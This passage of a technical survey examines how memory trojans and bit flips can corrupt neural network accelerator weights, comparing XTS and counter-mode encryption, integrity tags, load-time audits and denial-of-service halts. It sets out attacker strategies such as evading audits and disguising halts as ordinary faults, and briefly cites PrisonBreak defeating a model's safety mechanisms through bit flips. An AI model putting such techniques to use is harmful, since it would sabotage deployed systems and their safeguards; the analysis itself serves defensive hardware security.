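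Santriaji and colleagues were summarizing a fuller study by some of the same researchers, *Exploration of Bitflip's Effect on DNN Accuracy in Plaintext and Ciphertext* (Thomas, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023). That study examines how number format affects the damage from a flip and evaluates four software methods for detecting flips, none of which depends on the network's structure.

### XTS scrambles sixteen bytes

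XTS treats memory as a series of 16-byte units and uses two keys, *K*1 and *K*2. For unit number *j* within a memory block, the engine computes a tweak from the block's address and then encrypts the data:

*T_j* = *E_K2*(address) × *α^j*

*C_j* = *E_K1*(*P_j* XOR *T_j*) XOR *T_j*

Here *α* is a fixed constant, and the multiplication follows special rules that keep the result at 128 bits. The tweak makes equal data encrypt differently at different addresses. To decrypt, the engine computes

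*P_j* = *D_K1*(*C_j* XOR *T_j*) XOR *T_j*,

where *D_K1* is AES decryption.

If the attacker flips a bit of *C_j*, decrypting the altered value with *D_K1* scrambles it. Wang and colleagues say that about half of the decrypted bits flip at random. Mouha (2023) likewise says, in slides for a NIST workshop, that without a tag, a flipped bit affects the corresponding bit in counter mode and the corresponding 16-byte block in XTS.

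Those 16 bytes hold sixteen int8 weights or eight bf16 weights, and the attacker can't change one without scrambling the others. A particular int8 weight in the unit has about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its old value. Knowing the weights doesn't help, because the attacker can't use the formula to calculate which ciphertext would decrypt to a chosen *P\**. Premise 2 is therefore true of XTS, at least within a unit.

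The attacker still chooses which unit to scramble and when, which can be enough to control which object the network has trouble recognizing. Suppose a classifier's last layer stores 512 int8 weights for each class, one class after another. The weights for "stop sign" then fill 32 units. An attacker who knows where they are could randomize all of them with 32 flips and leave the other classes' weights intact. The network would then have trouble recognizing stop signs, though the attacker couldn't choose what it answered instead.

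XTS corruption is also repeatable because XTS has no version number. As long as the key stays the same, the same change to the same ciphertext at the same address always produces the same wrong weights. An attacker who can observe the network's answers could try different changes and keep one that is useful. Getting a particular value into one int8 weight would take about 256 attempts on average, though each attempt would also randomize the other 15 weights in the unit. This search would be difficult for a circuit working alone, but more realistic if an accomplice could send inputs to the model and reprogram the trojan.

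### Spreading the error makes it harder to tolerate

A scrambled unit is much more likely than a single flipped bit to change a network's answers. Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues (2020) tested this on a small classifier with 283 weights in *Evaluating Data Encryption Effects on the Resilience of an Artificial Neural Network*. They flipped one bit at a time in the stored weights and counted how often the results changed with no error raised. This happened in 24 percent of cases without encryption, 21.8 percent with counter mode and 98 percent with cipher block chaining (CBC).

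CBC spreads errors in a similar way to XTS. One flip scrambles a whole 16-byte block and also flips one bit in the next block. The classifier stored its weights as 64-bit numbers, so each scrambled block held two weights. For the 98 percent figure, a flip counted as harmful if it changed the classification results at all, so the figure doesn't mean that the classifier got 98 percent of its answers wrong.

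In *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms* (2021), Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network, with about 3.3 million weights. Counter mode again made no notable difference compared with no encryption, while CBC led to many undetected errors. They were studying accidental faults, such as those from radiation, and say that encryption alone can't detect every corruption of memory.

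Propagating CBC was the one exception among the modes tested. It carries an error through every later block, so the error usually reaches the padding, the filler bytes at the end of the data. A check of the padding then caught 99.4 percent of single flips in the small classifier and 99.9 percent in LeNet-5. But it is the check that detects the flips, not the encryption itself, and an accelerator would have to decrypt the whole model from start to finish before it could rely on any of the weights.

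The error-correcting codes in server memory cannot replace such a check. A common code repairs one wrong bit in each word and detects two. Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020) point out in *MILR* that a single uncorrected error in XTS ciphertext becomes many errors after decryption, more than such a code can repair. A code that covers the ciphertext would repair a single flip made inside a memory chip. But the code uses no secret key, so a trojan that can also reach its check bits could change them to match the altered data. A trojan in a single memory chip may be unable to do this, because the check bits are often in a different chip.

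Ponader and colleagues propose repairing the weights mathematically instead. Their software keeps known inputs and outputs for parts of the network in reliable storage. If a layer produces the wrong output, the software solves for the weights that would give the right one. On an MNIST network, this preserved 99.9 percent of the original accuracy when one weight in 2,000 had all its bits inverted. The method needed 6.81 megabytes of extra storage, slightly more than the 6.68 megabytes for a full backup of the weights.

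The test by Ponader and colleagues is also milder than a real XTS error. They inverted all 32 bits of a weight, which turns 0.05 into about −90, but random bits often give far larger values. They also picked individual weights at random, while XTS would scramble four neighbouring 32-bit weights at once.

### Which designs use which mode

Academic accelerator designs mostly use counter mode. Xuan and colleagues, who review designs including SEAL, GuardNN, MGX, TNPU and Securator, say that such schemes typically combine counter mode with authentication tags. SEAL also leaves some of the data unencrypted to reduce overhead. A trojan could read and change that part directly, so premise 1 fails for it regardless of the encryption mode.

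Processor memory encryption has moved the other way, from counter mode to XTS. According to Wang and colleagues, the first version of Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs, used counter mode. Its successor uses XTS, as do Intel's Total Memory Encryption (TME) and its multi-key version. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, report that AMD's SME and SEV also use XTS.

Intel (2022) confirms that TME encrypts all data on the external memory buses with AES-XTS and 256-bit keys. According to a later Intel document, TME can also use 128-bit keys, and both SGX and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, can be built on its multi-key version. Intel (2026) lists three encryption schemes, only one of which adds integrity protection. A model running on a server processor that uses either of the other two therefore has roughly the protection described above for XTS alone.

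Accelerators and processors differ mainly in how much overhead encryption adds. Counter mode's version numbers have high overhead on a processor, especially when a program jumps around in memory. XTS doesn't need them but can't start decrypting until the data arrives. On an Intel server processor, Wang and colleagues found that TME added 10 nanoseconds to each memory access and slowed programs with irregular access patterns by an average of 9 percent.

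Accelerators that generate version numbers on the chip avoid this overhead, and *SeDA* gives further reasons to choose counter mode. The same AES circuit can both encrypt and decrypt, which saves chip area, and the engine can prepare the pad while the data is still in transit.

That head start may matter less for neural networks. Wang and colleagues say that fetching data in advance effectively hides XTS's delay when access patterns are regular, and weights are read in a very regular pattern. A designer who has decided against tags could therefore consider XTS, with a larger encryption engine as the main drawback. XTS would prevent an attacker from writing a chosen weight, but it would also make each flip more destructive. Whether premise 2 holds for the RTX PRO 6000 also depends on which mode the card uses.

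### What encryption removes in either mode

Both modes disable two important parts of the memory-controller trojan that Zhao, Hu and their colleagues designed. One is the trigger, which fails because the circuit can't recognize the fractal in encrypted pixels.

Counter mode encrypts the same picture differently each time because the version number changes with every write. XTS produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address, but a camera is unlikely to deliver exactly the same pixels twice.

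Encryption also stops the payload that writes zeros from controlling the decrypted values. If the trojan overwrites a stretch of ciphertext with zeros, the accelerator decrypts it to values that look random. In counter mode, it computes 0 XOR pad, which is the pad. In XTS, it computes *D_K1*(*T_j*) XOR *T_j*.

To make a value decrypt to zero in counter mode, the trojan would have to replace the ciphertext with the pad itself. It can compute the pad by XORing the ciphertext with the plaintext, but only if it has the plaintext. It normally doesn't have the plaintext feature maps, since they depend on the input. It may well have the plaintext weights, and in a public model it could set any weight it can locate to zero.

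Inputs and feature maps can also be partly predictable. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, so a feature map often contains many zeros. If a trojan XORs some value into a stretch of the feature map, it writes that value wherever there was a zero and produces unpredictable values elsewhere.

Something similar could happen with images. Software often adds a plain border to make a picture square. An attacker who knows the border's colour and location could write an adversarial patch into it exactly, despite the encryption. A black border would also supply the blank surroundings that Hu and colleagues had to create to make their small patch effective. The trojan would need a cruder trigger than the fractal, and it isn't clear how well the patch would work at the edge of a picture.

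XTS prevents this kind of writing. Even an attacker who knows every pixel of the border can't work out what to write there, except by reusing ciphertext that the same address held before.

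## Whether integrity checks catch altered weights

An integrity check catches an altered weight if the accelerator checks an authentication tag on every read and waits for the result before using the weight. This holds whether the trojan chose the new value or only scrambled the old one. Premise 3 fails if the accelerator has no tags, checks the weights only when it loads them, or computes with them before the check finishes. Designers have done all three, usually to save memory traffic.

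### One read, from fetch to verdict

*MGX* gives the usual formula for a tag:

tag = *H_K*(*C*, address, version)

*C* is the encrypted block. *H_K* is a keyed hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string of bits that depends on a secret key *K*. The accelerator stores the tag in external memory with the block, and a later read goes as follows:

1. The accelerator requests the block, and the memory returns the encrypted data and the stored tag. Both may have passed through a trojan.
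2. The accelerator takes the address from its own request and the version number from its own counters, so a trojan in the memory can't change either.
3. It recomputes the tag from the data it received, the address and the version number.
4. If the two tags match, it decrypts the block and uses the weights. If they don't, it rejects the block.

In the earlier counter mode example, a single flip turned a weight of +3 into −125. That flip changes *C*, so the recomputed tag no longer matches the stored one, and the accelerator rejects the block before −125 reaches an arithmetic unit. The trojan could replace the stored tag too, but it can't compute a matching one without the key. A valid tag from another address wouldn't match either, and the version number is meant to rule out old data from the same address.

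### The odds of a forged tag

A trojan without the key has to guess the tag. If the tag has *t* bits and the hash function is sound, each guess succeeds with probability 2^−*t*, and the probability that at least one of *q* guesses succeeds is at most about *q* × 2^−*t*.

*MGX* uses 64-bit tags, so an altered block has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 chance of being accepted on each attempt. A trojan making a million attempts per second for a year would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of getting one altered block accepted. At the same rate, it could try every possible 32-bit tag in 72 minutes.

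A well-designed accelerator wouldn't allow that many failures. Intel's memory encryption engine (Gueron, 2016) discards the data at the first mismatch and locks the memory controller until a reset creates new keys. An attacker therefore gets only one failed attempt per key. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang et al., 2026), an integrity scheme for accelerators that run language models, locks a key after 64 failures. Its tags are 128 bits long, so an attacker has a chance of about 2^−122 of forging one before the key locks.

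Qi and colleagues add that attempts on different devices have to be counted together. For example, a trojan that is in a million accelerators and makes 64 attempts on each would have about a 1.5 percent chance of getting past a 32-bit tag on at least one of them. With a 64-bit tag, the chance would be about 1 in 290 billion.

### Detection without randomization

Premise 3 doesn't depend on premise 2. The tag in *MGX* covers the ciphertext, so the accelerator can compare tags without decrypting anything. A flipped ciphertext bit causes a mismatch whether it would have decrypted to one wrong bit, as in counter mode, or to 16 scrambled bytes, as in XTS. Tags would also protect unencrypted weights. *SILK*, for example, protects the integrity of data but not its secrecy.

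Without tags, encryption can hinder a chosen change to the weights only by randomizing the result, and counter mode does not do this. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a design of this kind to prevent people from copying models off phones and similar devices. The design decrypts the weights in counter mode as they stream into the accelerator, and its decryption procedure does not check a tag.

Naskar argues that the design defeats an attacker who moves encrypted blocks, because a block decrypts incorrectly at the wrong address. This keeps the weights secret, but the accelerator still computes with the incorrect data. A trojan that instead flips bits without moving the block can make exactly the change the attacker wants.

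Intel left integrity tags out of the server version of SGX so that it could encrypt more memory. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi's *Securator*, the first version checked integrity but could protect at most 256 megabytes, while the server version encrypts up to 512 gigabytes without hardware integrity or replay protection. Intel says attacks through an interposer on the memory bus are outside the scope of its XTS-based encryption.

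### Why codes and checksums need a key

The error-correcting codes in server memory can't replace a tag because they use no secret key. The usual codes are also linear, which makes their check bits especially easy to adjust. If the trojan flips the bits in a mask *D*, then

check(*C* XOR *D*) = check(*C*) XOR check(*D*).

The trojan therefore XORs check(*D*) into the stored check bits, and the altered word passes the check. This doesn't require knowing *C*, so the attacker can compute check(*D*) before the chip ships.

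A trojan that can't reach the check bits can still avoid detection by using a mask with check(*D*) = 0, which leaves the existing check bits valid. In the common server code, some combinations of four flips meet this condition. The trojan is limited to such changes, but the attacker can work them out in advance. Cyclic redundancy checks, the checksums common in networks and storage, have essentially the same weakness.

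A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 isn't linear, and nobody knows a practical way to find two blocks with the same hash. But if the hash has no key and sits in external memory, the trojan can replace it along with the block.

An unkeyed hash works if the accelerator keeps it on the chip, but storing hashes for a whole model takes a lot of space. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights fills about 27 million chunks of 512 bytes, and a 32-byte hash for each chunk would take up 875 megabytes. With a key, the accelerator can leave the tags in untrusted memory, because the trojan can overwrite them but can't compute valid new ones.

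### Checking once, at load time

Hashing all the weights once, when the accelerator loads the model, adds much less overhead than checking every read. But as Qi and colleagues point out, authenticating a model at load time doesn't guarantee its integrity during inference.

The accelerator has to fetch a large model's weights again after hashing them, and nothing guarantees that the second copy matches the first. A trojan on the data path can pass on the true weights during the audit and altered ones afterwards. Repeating the audit doesn't help if the trojan passes on the true weights during every audit.

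The trojan has to distinguish an audit from inference, but this may not be hard. An audit reads the whole model and writes almost nothing, while inference normally mixes reads of weights with reads and writes of feature maps. The trojan that Zhao and colleagues designed already tracks the ratio of reads to writes. A simpler circuit could wait until it had counted more requests than any startup check produces.

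NVIDIA's confidential computing seems unable to detect weights altered by a trojan in the GPU's memory, since Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no further tag check when the GPU reads its own memory.

A load-time hash can still prove that the right model arrived. *GuardNN* hashes the weights as it imports them and can sign that hash together with the output, so a remote user can verify which model the accelerator loaded. With the hash alone, if the weights were altered after loading, the accelerator could compute an output from the altered weights and still sign it with the hash of the correct ones. *GuardNN* avoids this by enabling the hashing and the per-read tags together.

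Small networks are an exception. MobileNet, an image classifier, has 4.2 million weights, which at one byte each would fit in the 24 megabytes of on-chip memory in *GuardNN*'s simulations. If the accelerator checks the weights as it loads them and then keeps them on the chip, it uses the same copy it checked.

### GuardNN with and without tags

*GuardNN* lets the user choose whether to turn on integrity protection at the start of a session. The choice decides whether premise 3 holds.

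With the confidentiality-only option, the accelerator encrypts its memory in counter mode without integrity tags. Tampering shouldn't make it reveal secret data, because none of its instructions can output that data unencrypted and its memory accesses don't depend on secret values. But an attacker can still change the weights by altering the ciphertext.

With the integrity option, the accelerator also stores a tag for each 512-byte chunk of data. It uses this chunk size because it writes 512 bytes at a time. Each chunk holds 512 int8 weights or 256 bf16 weights, and a flipped bit anywhere in it makes the whole chunk fail the check.

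Only the confidentiality option has a working prototype, built on a reprogrammable chip, and it slowed the accelerator by at most 3.1 percent. The integrity option has only been simulated, and the paper reports its overhead inconsistently. The text gives an average of 1.05 percent for inference, but a table gives a factor of 1.05 for one network, which the text describes as 5 percent. The average also seems more likely to be a factor of 1.05, since the text gives the overhead of conventional protection as a factor of 1.25. On either reading, the integrity tags add no more than about one percentage point to the overhead of encryption alone.

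If that figure is right, there is little reason to omit the tags. But Shrivastava and Sarangi dispute the use of 512-byte chunks. They say it forces the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which they found impractical for modern image networks. When they simulated *GuardNN* with 64-byte blocks instead, performance fell by nearly 64 percent.

The objection applies more to feature maps than to weights. One layer writes a feature map and another reads it, perhaps in differently shaped pieces. The loading software writes the weights once and can arrange them to suit the layer that reads them, so a designer protecting only weights could probably use large chunks without this problem.

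### One tag for more data

The main drawback of tags is the extra memory traffic. An 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block increases traffic by 12.5 percent. In *SeDA*'s simulations of a server accelerator, *MGX* slowed inference by 10.93 percent with 64-byte blocks and 4.28 percent with 512-byte blocks. *SeDA*'s own scheme, which combines many tags into one, slowed it by less than 1 percent.

*MGX* matches the size of the protected block to the amount of data the accelerator moves at a time. A sound 64-bit tag misses a change with probability 2^−64 whether it covers 64 bytes or 64 megabytes, so a larger block doesn't weaken detection. But the accelerator has to receive the entire block before it can verify any of it. It needs enough buffer space to hold the data until then, or it has to start computing with unverified weights.

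*Securator* and *SeDA* go further by XORing the tags of all the blocks in a layer:

layer tag = tag_1 XOR tag_2 XOR … XOR tag_*n*

If one block changes, its tag changes, and so does the combined tag. The accelerator needs to keep only the combined tag, which is small enough to stay on the chip.

Combining block tags with XOR allows what *SeDA* calls the re-permutation attack, because the order of the tags doesn't affect the result. For example, the tags 1010, 0110 and 0011 give 1111 in any order. If each tag depends only on the contents of its block, a trojan can swap two blocks without changing the layer tag, knowing the key or forging anything.

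The attacker's gain from a swap depends on the encryption. Xuan and colleagues say the swapped pieces decrypt correctly but end up in the wrong places. *SeDA* says swapping can prevent correct decryption, which happens if the encryption depends on the address, as in counter mode and XTS. In that case, the trojan gets random corruption past the check but can't use the swap to choose new weights.

Both papers prevent the attack by including the block's address, version number, layer and position in its tag. XOR still ignores the order of the tags, but moving a block changes its tag. *Securator*, which both papers criticize, already includes the layer, feature map, version number and position in each block's 256-bit tag, so the attack works against simpler schemes but not against *Securator*'s published formula.

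*Securator*'s handling of repeated reads looks more vulnerable. An accelerator may fetch the same weights several times while it computes one layer, and *Securator* XORs together the tags from all the reads of read-only data. Two equal tags cancel, so the result should be zero after an even number of reads and equal to the first read's tag after an odd number. Now suppose that the accelerator reads a block *B* three times, and the trojan returns the true block first and the same altered block *B'* twice. The result is

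tag(*B*) XOR tag(*B'*) XOR tag(*B'*) = tag(*B*),

which is exactly what the check expects. The accelerator could close this gap by comparing each complete pass over the weights with a trusted layer tag, instead of combining the passes.

Combined tags can also cause false alarms. Xuan and colleagues note that if two layers divide the same feature map into different pieces, the tags won't match even if nobody has tampered with the data. They solve this by choosing a block size that divides evenly into both kinds of pieces.

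### When the verdict comes too late

Premise 3 requires the accelerator to catch an altered weight before computing with it. The more data a tag covers, the harder this becomes.

| Design | Data covered by one check | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| *GuardNN*, integrity option | 512-byte chunk | After the chunk arrives |
| *MGX* | One unit of data movement | After the unit arrives |
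| *Securator* | One layer's output | After the next layer has read it |
| *SeDA*, layer tag | One layer | After the accelerator has read the layer |
| *SeDA*, model tag | All the weights | At the end of inference |

Qi and colleagues list *SeDA* and *Securator* among the designs that compute before verification. Premise 3, as worded, is false of such designs, but they can still meet the standard of detecting a change before it affects an output, though only if the accelerator holds back its answer until the tag check passes. With *SeDA*'s model tag, this should add little delay, because the accelerator finishes reading the weights at about the time it finishes computing the answer.

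Withholding the output until the integrity check finishes isn't always enough. Mixture-of-experts language models use only some of their weights for each token and choose which ones during the computation. An altered weight could change which addresses the accelerator reads next, and anyone watching the memory would see this before the check finished. A single tag for the whole model would also need changes, because the accelerator never reads all the weights in one pass.

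*SILK* tries to get an early result without the traffic of many small tags. It divides 4-bit weights into units of 512 and hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of the weights themselves. These bits, written as *z*, must satisfy

*H z* = *c*,

where *H* is a secret matrix of zeros and ones, and *c* is a value that the accelerator computes with a key from the unit's other bits and the preceding data. The check is linear, like an error-correcting code, but the attacker doesn't know which bits it combines.

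An attacker who tries many changes might learn something about the secret *H*, so Qi and colleagues add another safeguard. The accelerator holds each unit that passes its check in a buffer and uses it only after at least one more unit has passed. An altered unit makes the next value of *c* unpredictable, so even an attacker who knew *H* would have to guess. With 64 failures allowed, the chance of an altered unit reaching the arithmetic units is about 1 in a billion. The results then stay on the chip until a 128-bit tag confirms the whole segment of 32 units.

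On a language model with half a billion weights, *SILK* added 0.41 percent to the time needed to read the weights in simulated hardware, compared with 1.95 percent for a similar scheme with separate tags. Changing the lowest bits raised the tested 4-bit models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by less than 0.4 percent on average. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The threat model suits the trojans discussed here unusually well because it treats both the memory and the memory controller as untrusted.

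## Denial of service through corruption and forced halts

An attacker who can only corrupt data at random can still take an accelerator out of service. Without authentication tags, the accelerator computes with the corrupted weights, and one scrambled block may be enough to ruin its answers if the weights are in bf16. Adding tags makes the accelerator reject the block, but it then has to recover or stop, and a trojan can force this as often as the attacker likes.

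### What a scrambled block contains

In XTS mode, one flipped bit scrambles eight bf16 weights. Each one's top exponent bit is then 1, and its magnitude at least 2, half the time. All eight weights stay below 2 with probability (1/2)^8 = 1/256, so

P(at least one weight of magnitude 2 or more) = 1 − 1/256 = 255/256,

or 99.6 percent, counting infinities and NaNs.

The largest of the eight weights is usually far bigger than 2, a value that might do little harm. By the same reasoning, it has a 90 percent chance of reaching 2^65 and about an even chance of reaching 2^107, which is more than 10^32. There is also a 3 percent chance that at least one of the eight is an infinity or a NaN. A sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single NaN can spread through the rest of the computation.

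In counter mode, flipping a random bit of a bf16 weight hits the top exponent bit only one time in 16, but an attacker can choose which bit to flip.

A scrambled int8 weight stays within the format's range of -128 to 127. On average it is 64 steps from zero, or 0.64 at the scale of 0.01 used earlier. That is a large error for a weight of 0.05, but it can't overwhelm a whole layer as a weight of 10^32 can.

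An int8 model still contains some numbers in other formats. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, note that the scale factors on ordinary processors are often 32-bit floating-point numbers, and that one flip in a scale factor can reduce a network to random guessing. They also flipped the bits of a compiled digit-recognition network one at a time and ran each altered version on a commercial accelerator. Between a fifth and a quarter of the flips crashed the program, locked up the device or badly reduced accuracy. But the file was only 5.8 kilobytes and included instructions as well as weights. In a large model, nearly all the bits belong to weights, so a random flip would rarely hit anything else.

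### Searched flips and random flips

Most of the alarming results on bit flips come from attackers who searched for the best bits. The standard early example is from Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their search works in rounds:

1. The attacker runs a small sample of images through the network and calculates how strongly each weight bit affects the error.
2. In each layer, the attacker flips the most influential bit, records the error and restores the bit.
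3. The attacker keeps the one flip that increased the error most, and starts the next round.

In an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93 million weight bits, flipping 13 bits chosen by a search cut accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1 percentage point.

This comparison offers only limited reassurance about int8. Scrambling one 16-byte unit flips about 64 bits, so scrambling two exceeds the 100 flips in the test, and a trojan on the data path can scramble any number of units.

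An attacker hardly needs to search for the right bit to flip when the weights are floating-point. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make ResNet-18 malfunction. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) simulated a Rowhammer attacker with no control over where the flips landed. They used records of real flips from 12 memory setups and ran the attack 25 times on each, against the image classifier VGG16 with 32-bit weights. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs per setup lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs, so the damage usually came with no error message. In an 8-bit version of a small digit-recognition network, no single flip in any weight could do that much harm.

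Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this kind of attack on a real GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction turned off. They attacked five image classifiers with weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bf16. The hardware determined which bit position flipped, but they shifted the model in memory so that each attempt hit a different, randomly chosen weight. They reported the worst result of 50 attempts.

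Flipping the top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent, while flipping a mantissa bit hardly changed it. Reporting the worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the effect of one random flip, but eight attempts with the top exponent bit were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99 percent. The results therefore support the estimate for scrambled bf16 blocks, in which about four of the eight weights have that bit set to 1.

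### What one flip does to a language model

Large language models are also vulnerable to a single flip if the attacker chooses it well. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. Their method gives each weight the score

|gradient| × largest change that one flip can make,

where the new value must stay within the normal range for that layer. It then tries out the 100 highest-scoring flips. For a 14-billion-weight model, this took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

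In bf16, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the attacker could target only int8 weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. It was enough in all 14 when the attacker could also target the few values that an int8 model keeps in floating point.

None of this shows that a random flip would break a language model. Guo and colleagues searched more than 200 billion bits for the most damaging ones and tested only the top 100 candidates, so we can't tell from their results how common such bits are. The researchers do say that random flips in floating-point models often produce extreme values and numerical errors. Random corruption of a language model would therefore probably be easy to notice, because the model would return nonsense or an error message instead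 of an answer. The evidence for this is indirect, since no experiment cited here scrambled whole 16-byte units in a language model.

Encryption that randomizes the result of tampering would thus prevent the subtler attacks. *TFL* (2026), a study of targeted bit flips in language models, describes two earlier examples. PrisonBreak bypassed a model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker made a model give wrong answers in fluent language. Both attacks depend on choosing which bits to flip, which XTS prevents.

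### Noticing the damage without tags

Random corruption of bf16 weights is also easy to detect, even without a key. On every read, the accelerator could check that the top exponent bit of each weight is 0, as it is in nearly all trained weights. A scrambled unit would pass this check with probability 1/256, and two scrambled units would both pass with probability 1/65,536. Designers would have to make exceptions for the few layers with larger weights.

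This check can't replace a tag. It can't detect corruption in int8 values, because every int8 value is legal, and in counter mode a trojan could pass every time by flipping other bits. The flips that Guo and colleagues found would also pass, because they stay within each layer's normal range.

A designer can also limit how far a corrupted value spreads. Hong and colleagues capped each neuron's output at the highest value seen in its layer during normal use. In the AlexNet image classifier, this reduced the share of weights vulnerable to a single bit flip from 47 to 5 percent, without reducing the network's accuracy when its weights were undamaged. In VGG16, 12 percent of weights remained vulnerable.

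*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring each layer's activations instead. Counters on the chip record statistics such as the share of zeros, and a small classifier labels them normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was up to 98 percent for vision models and 74 to 95 percent for language models, and the method slowed inference by about 10 percent. It is far less reliable than a 64-bit tag.

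BARE-AI can also repair suspicious weights by moving them towards typical values for their layer. This restored almost all of the vision models' accuracy, but only part of the language models'. The repair would probably not work against a trojan that alters weights as the chip reads them, because the repaired weights would pass through the same circuit.

### Recovery after a failed check

If the accelerator has tags, any flipped bit makes a block fail the check, so int8 no longer has an advantage over bf16.

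Accelerators and their operators have several ways to respond. All of them suit ordinary faults better than a trojan that remains in the memory.

| Response | What it fixes | What a persistent trojan can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the block again | A brief disturbance on the bus | Alter the next read too |
| Reload the weights | Bits that changed in storage | Alter the new copy |
| Replace the memory row with a spare | A weak or worn-out row | Corrupt the spare row |
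| Reset the chip and create new keys | A locked engine or exposed key | Flip bits without any key |
| Move the work to another accelerator | Any fault in the first one | Nothing, unless the other one contains it too |

Only the last response moves the work away from the trojan. Keeping a second copy of the weights in a different memory chip could also help if the trojan is in just one chip, but this doubles the memory needed and fails if the trojan is in the controller. The permanent fix is to replace the part, which for HBM means replacing the whole GPU, preferably with one that has memory from another supplier.

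The accelerator could also keep running without the rejected data, for example by treating the missing weights as zeros. A network can often still work after losing a few weights, but this would let an attacker choose which ones to remove. A trojan could delete all the weights in a block by flipping one bit in it, so an attacker who knew which blocks held the "stop sign" weights could delete only those. An accelerator that keeps running would therefore need the secret layout to hide which weights each block holds, whereas one that halts would not.

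The downtime from a forced halt depends on how long recovery takes. The best available figures come from error-correcting codes, not from tags. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer on an A6000 with error correction turned on. When the code detects two wrong bits in a word, which it can't repair, the GPU aborts all its work and stays unusable until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error per hour, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. A GPU that runs for an hour and then takes 20 minutes to recover is out of service a quarter of the time.

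A trojan could do much worse, because it doesn't have to hammer memory for an hour before each error. It could flip two bits every time the GPU restarts and keep the GPU out of service indefinitely. This would work on any accelerator that halts on uncorrectable memory errors, with or without tags. Tags make the attack easier, because one flipped bit is enough if no error-correcting code repairs it first.

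The attacker can also use the recovery procedure. NVIDIA's GPUs replace a memory row with a spare after an uncorrectable error, and Lin and colleagues report that a GPU qualifies for return as defective after nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 in total. A trojan could quickly cause nine errors in one bank.

Halting is also not a substitute for blocking the corrupted data. The same GPUs stop about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, and a program can still use the corrupted values during that time. Lin and colleagues exploited this delay to gain control of the system.

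### Hiding among ordinary faults

Users will soon return an accelerator that a trojan constantly halts. To stay in use longer, the trojan has to cause halts that are rare enough, and similar enough to those caused by memory faults, to be mistaken for them.

Such faults are common in large clusters. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or roughly once every three hours. Meta attributed 72 of these interruptions to HBM, so one more would have attracted little attention.

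For a single GPU, though, memory faults are rare. The 72 interruptions occurred over about 864,000 GPU-days, or one per GPU every 33 years. If they had struck GPUs at random, the chance that any of the GPUs would have two in the 54 days would have been only about 15 percent. A GPU that fails repeatedly therefore stands out. The operator would remove it, probably assuming it was defective rather than suspecting a trojan.

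An attacker who had put the trojan in every GPU could spread the halts out. If memory faults are independent, their total over 54 days has a standard deviation of about √72, or 8.5. An operator who knew the normal rate might become suspicious at about 17 extra halts, which is two standard deviations. That is one extra halt every three days across the cluster, or one per GPU every 140 years.

At this rate, the trojan would be hard to detect but would do little damage. Seventeen halts would add 4 percent to Meta's unexpected interruptions, and even with those interruptions Meta spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. If each extra halt lost about as much time as the others, the trojan would waste at most around half a percent of the time. The attacker may be able to cause more halts unnoticed on new hardware, because nobody knows its normal failure rate yet. But an operator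 who buys memory from two suppliers can compare their failure rates, which would differ if only one supplier's chips had the trojan.

Error correction normally repairs single flipped bits before the tag check and reports double ones, so a failed tag with no reported memory error would be unusual and worth investigating. A well-designed trojan would therefore flip two bits in the same word, which produces the familiar report of an uncorrectable error. On an accelerator without error correction, the operator would know only that the data had changed. *GPUHammer* reports that systems with GDDR memory, the kind used in the A6000, leave error correction off by default, and that turning it on slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 percent.

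Without tags or error correction, the trojan's damage would instead look like silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message. Meta blamed such corruption for only six of the interruptions. The true number may be higher, because operators can count only the incidents they discover.

A memory test may not reveal a trojan in a suspect GPU. A weak memory cell tends to fail again at the same address, but a trojan can stay inactive during the test. The technician would then find nothing wrong and might put the GPU back into service.

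### Halts at a chosen moment

A single halt can do serious harm if the attacker chooses when it happens, and it is easier to mistake for an ordinary fault than repeated halts are. Even with encrypted memory, the trojan can time the halt by counting requests. An accomplice could also send the model queries at prearranged intervals, and the trojan could use the resulting bursts of traffic as its signal to halt.

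A halt during training loses the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. If the operator saves a checkpoint every *T* minutes, a halt at a random moment loses *T*/2 minutes of work on average, while a halt just before the next save loses almost *T*. An attacker who times the halt can therefore at most double the average loss, and more frequent checkpoints reduce the loss in either case.

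Timing matters far more for a system that has to act immediately. The neural network accelerator in a car might run normally for years and then halt on a motorway. Moving the work to a second accelerator would solve this if the switch were fast enough and the second accelerator had no trojan. Two identical accelerators from the same batch would be a poor choice, because the same traffic could trigger a trojan in both.

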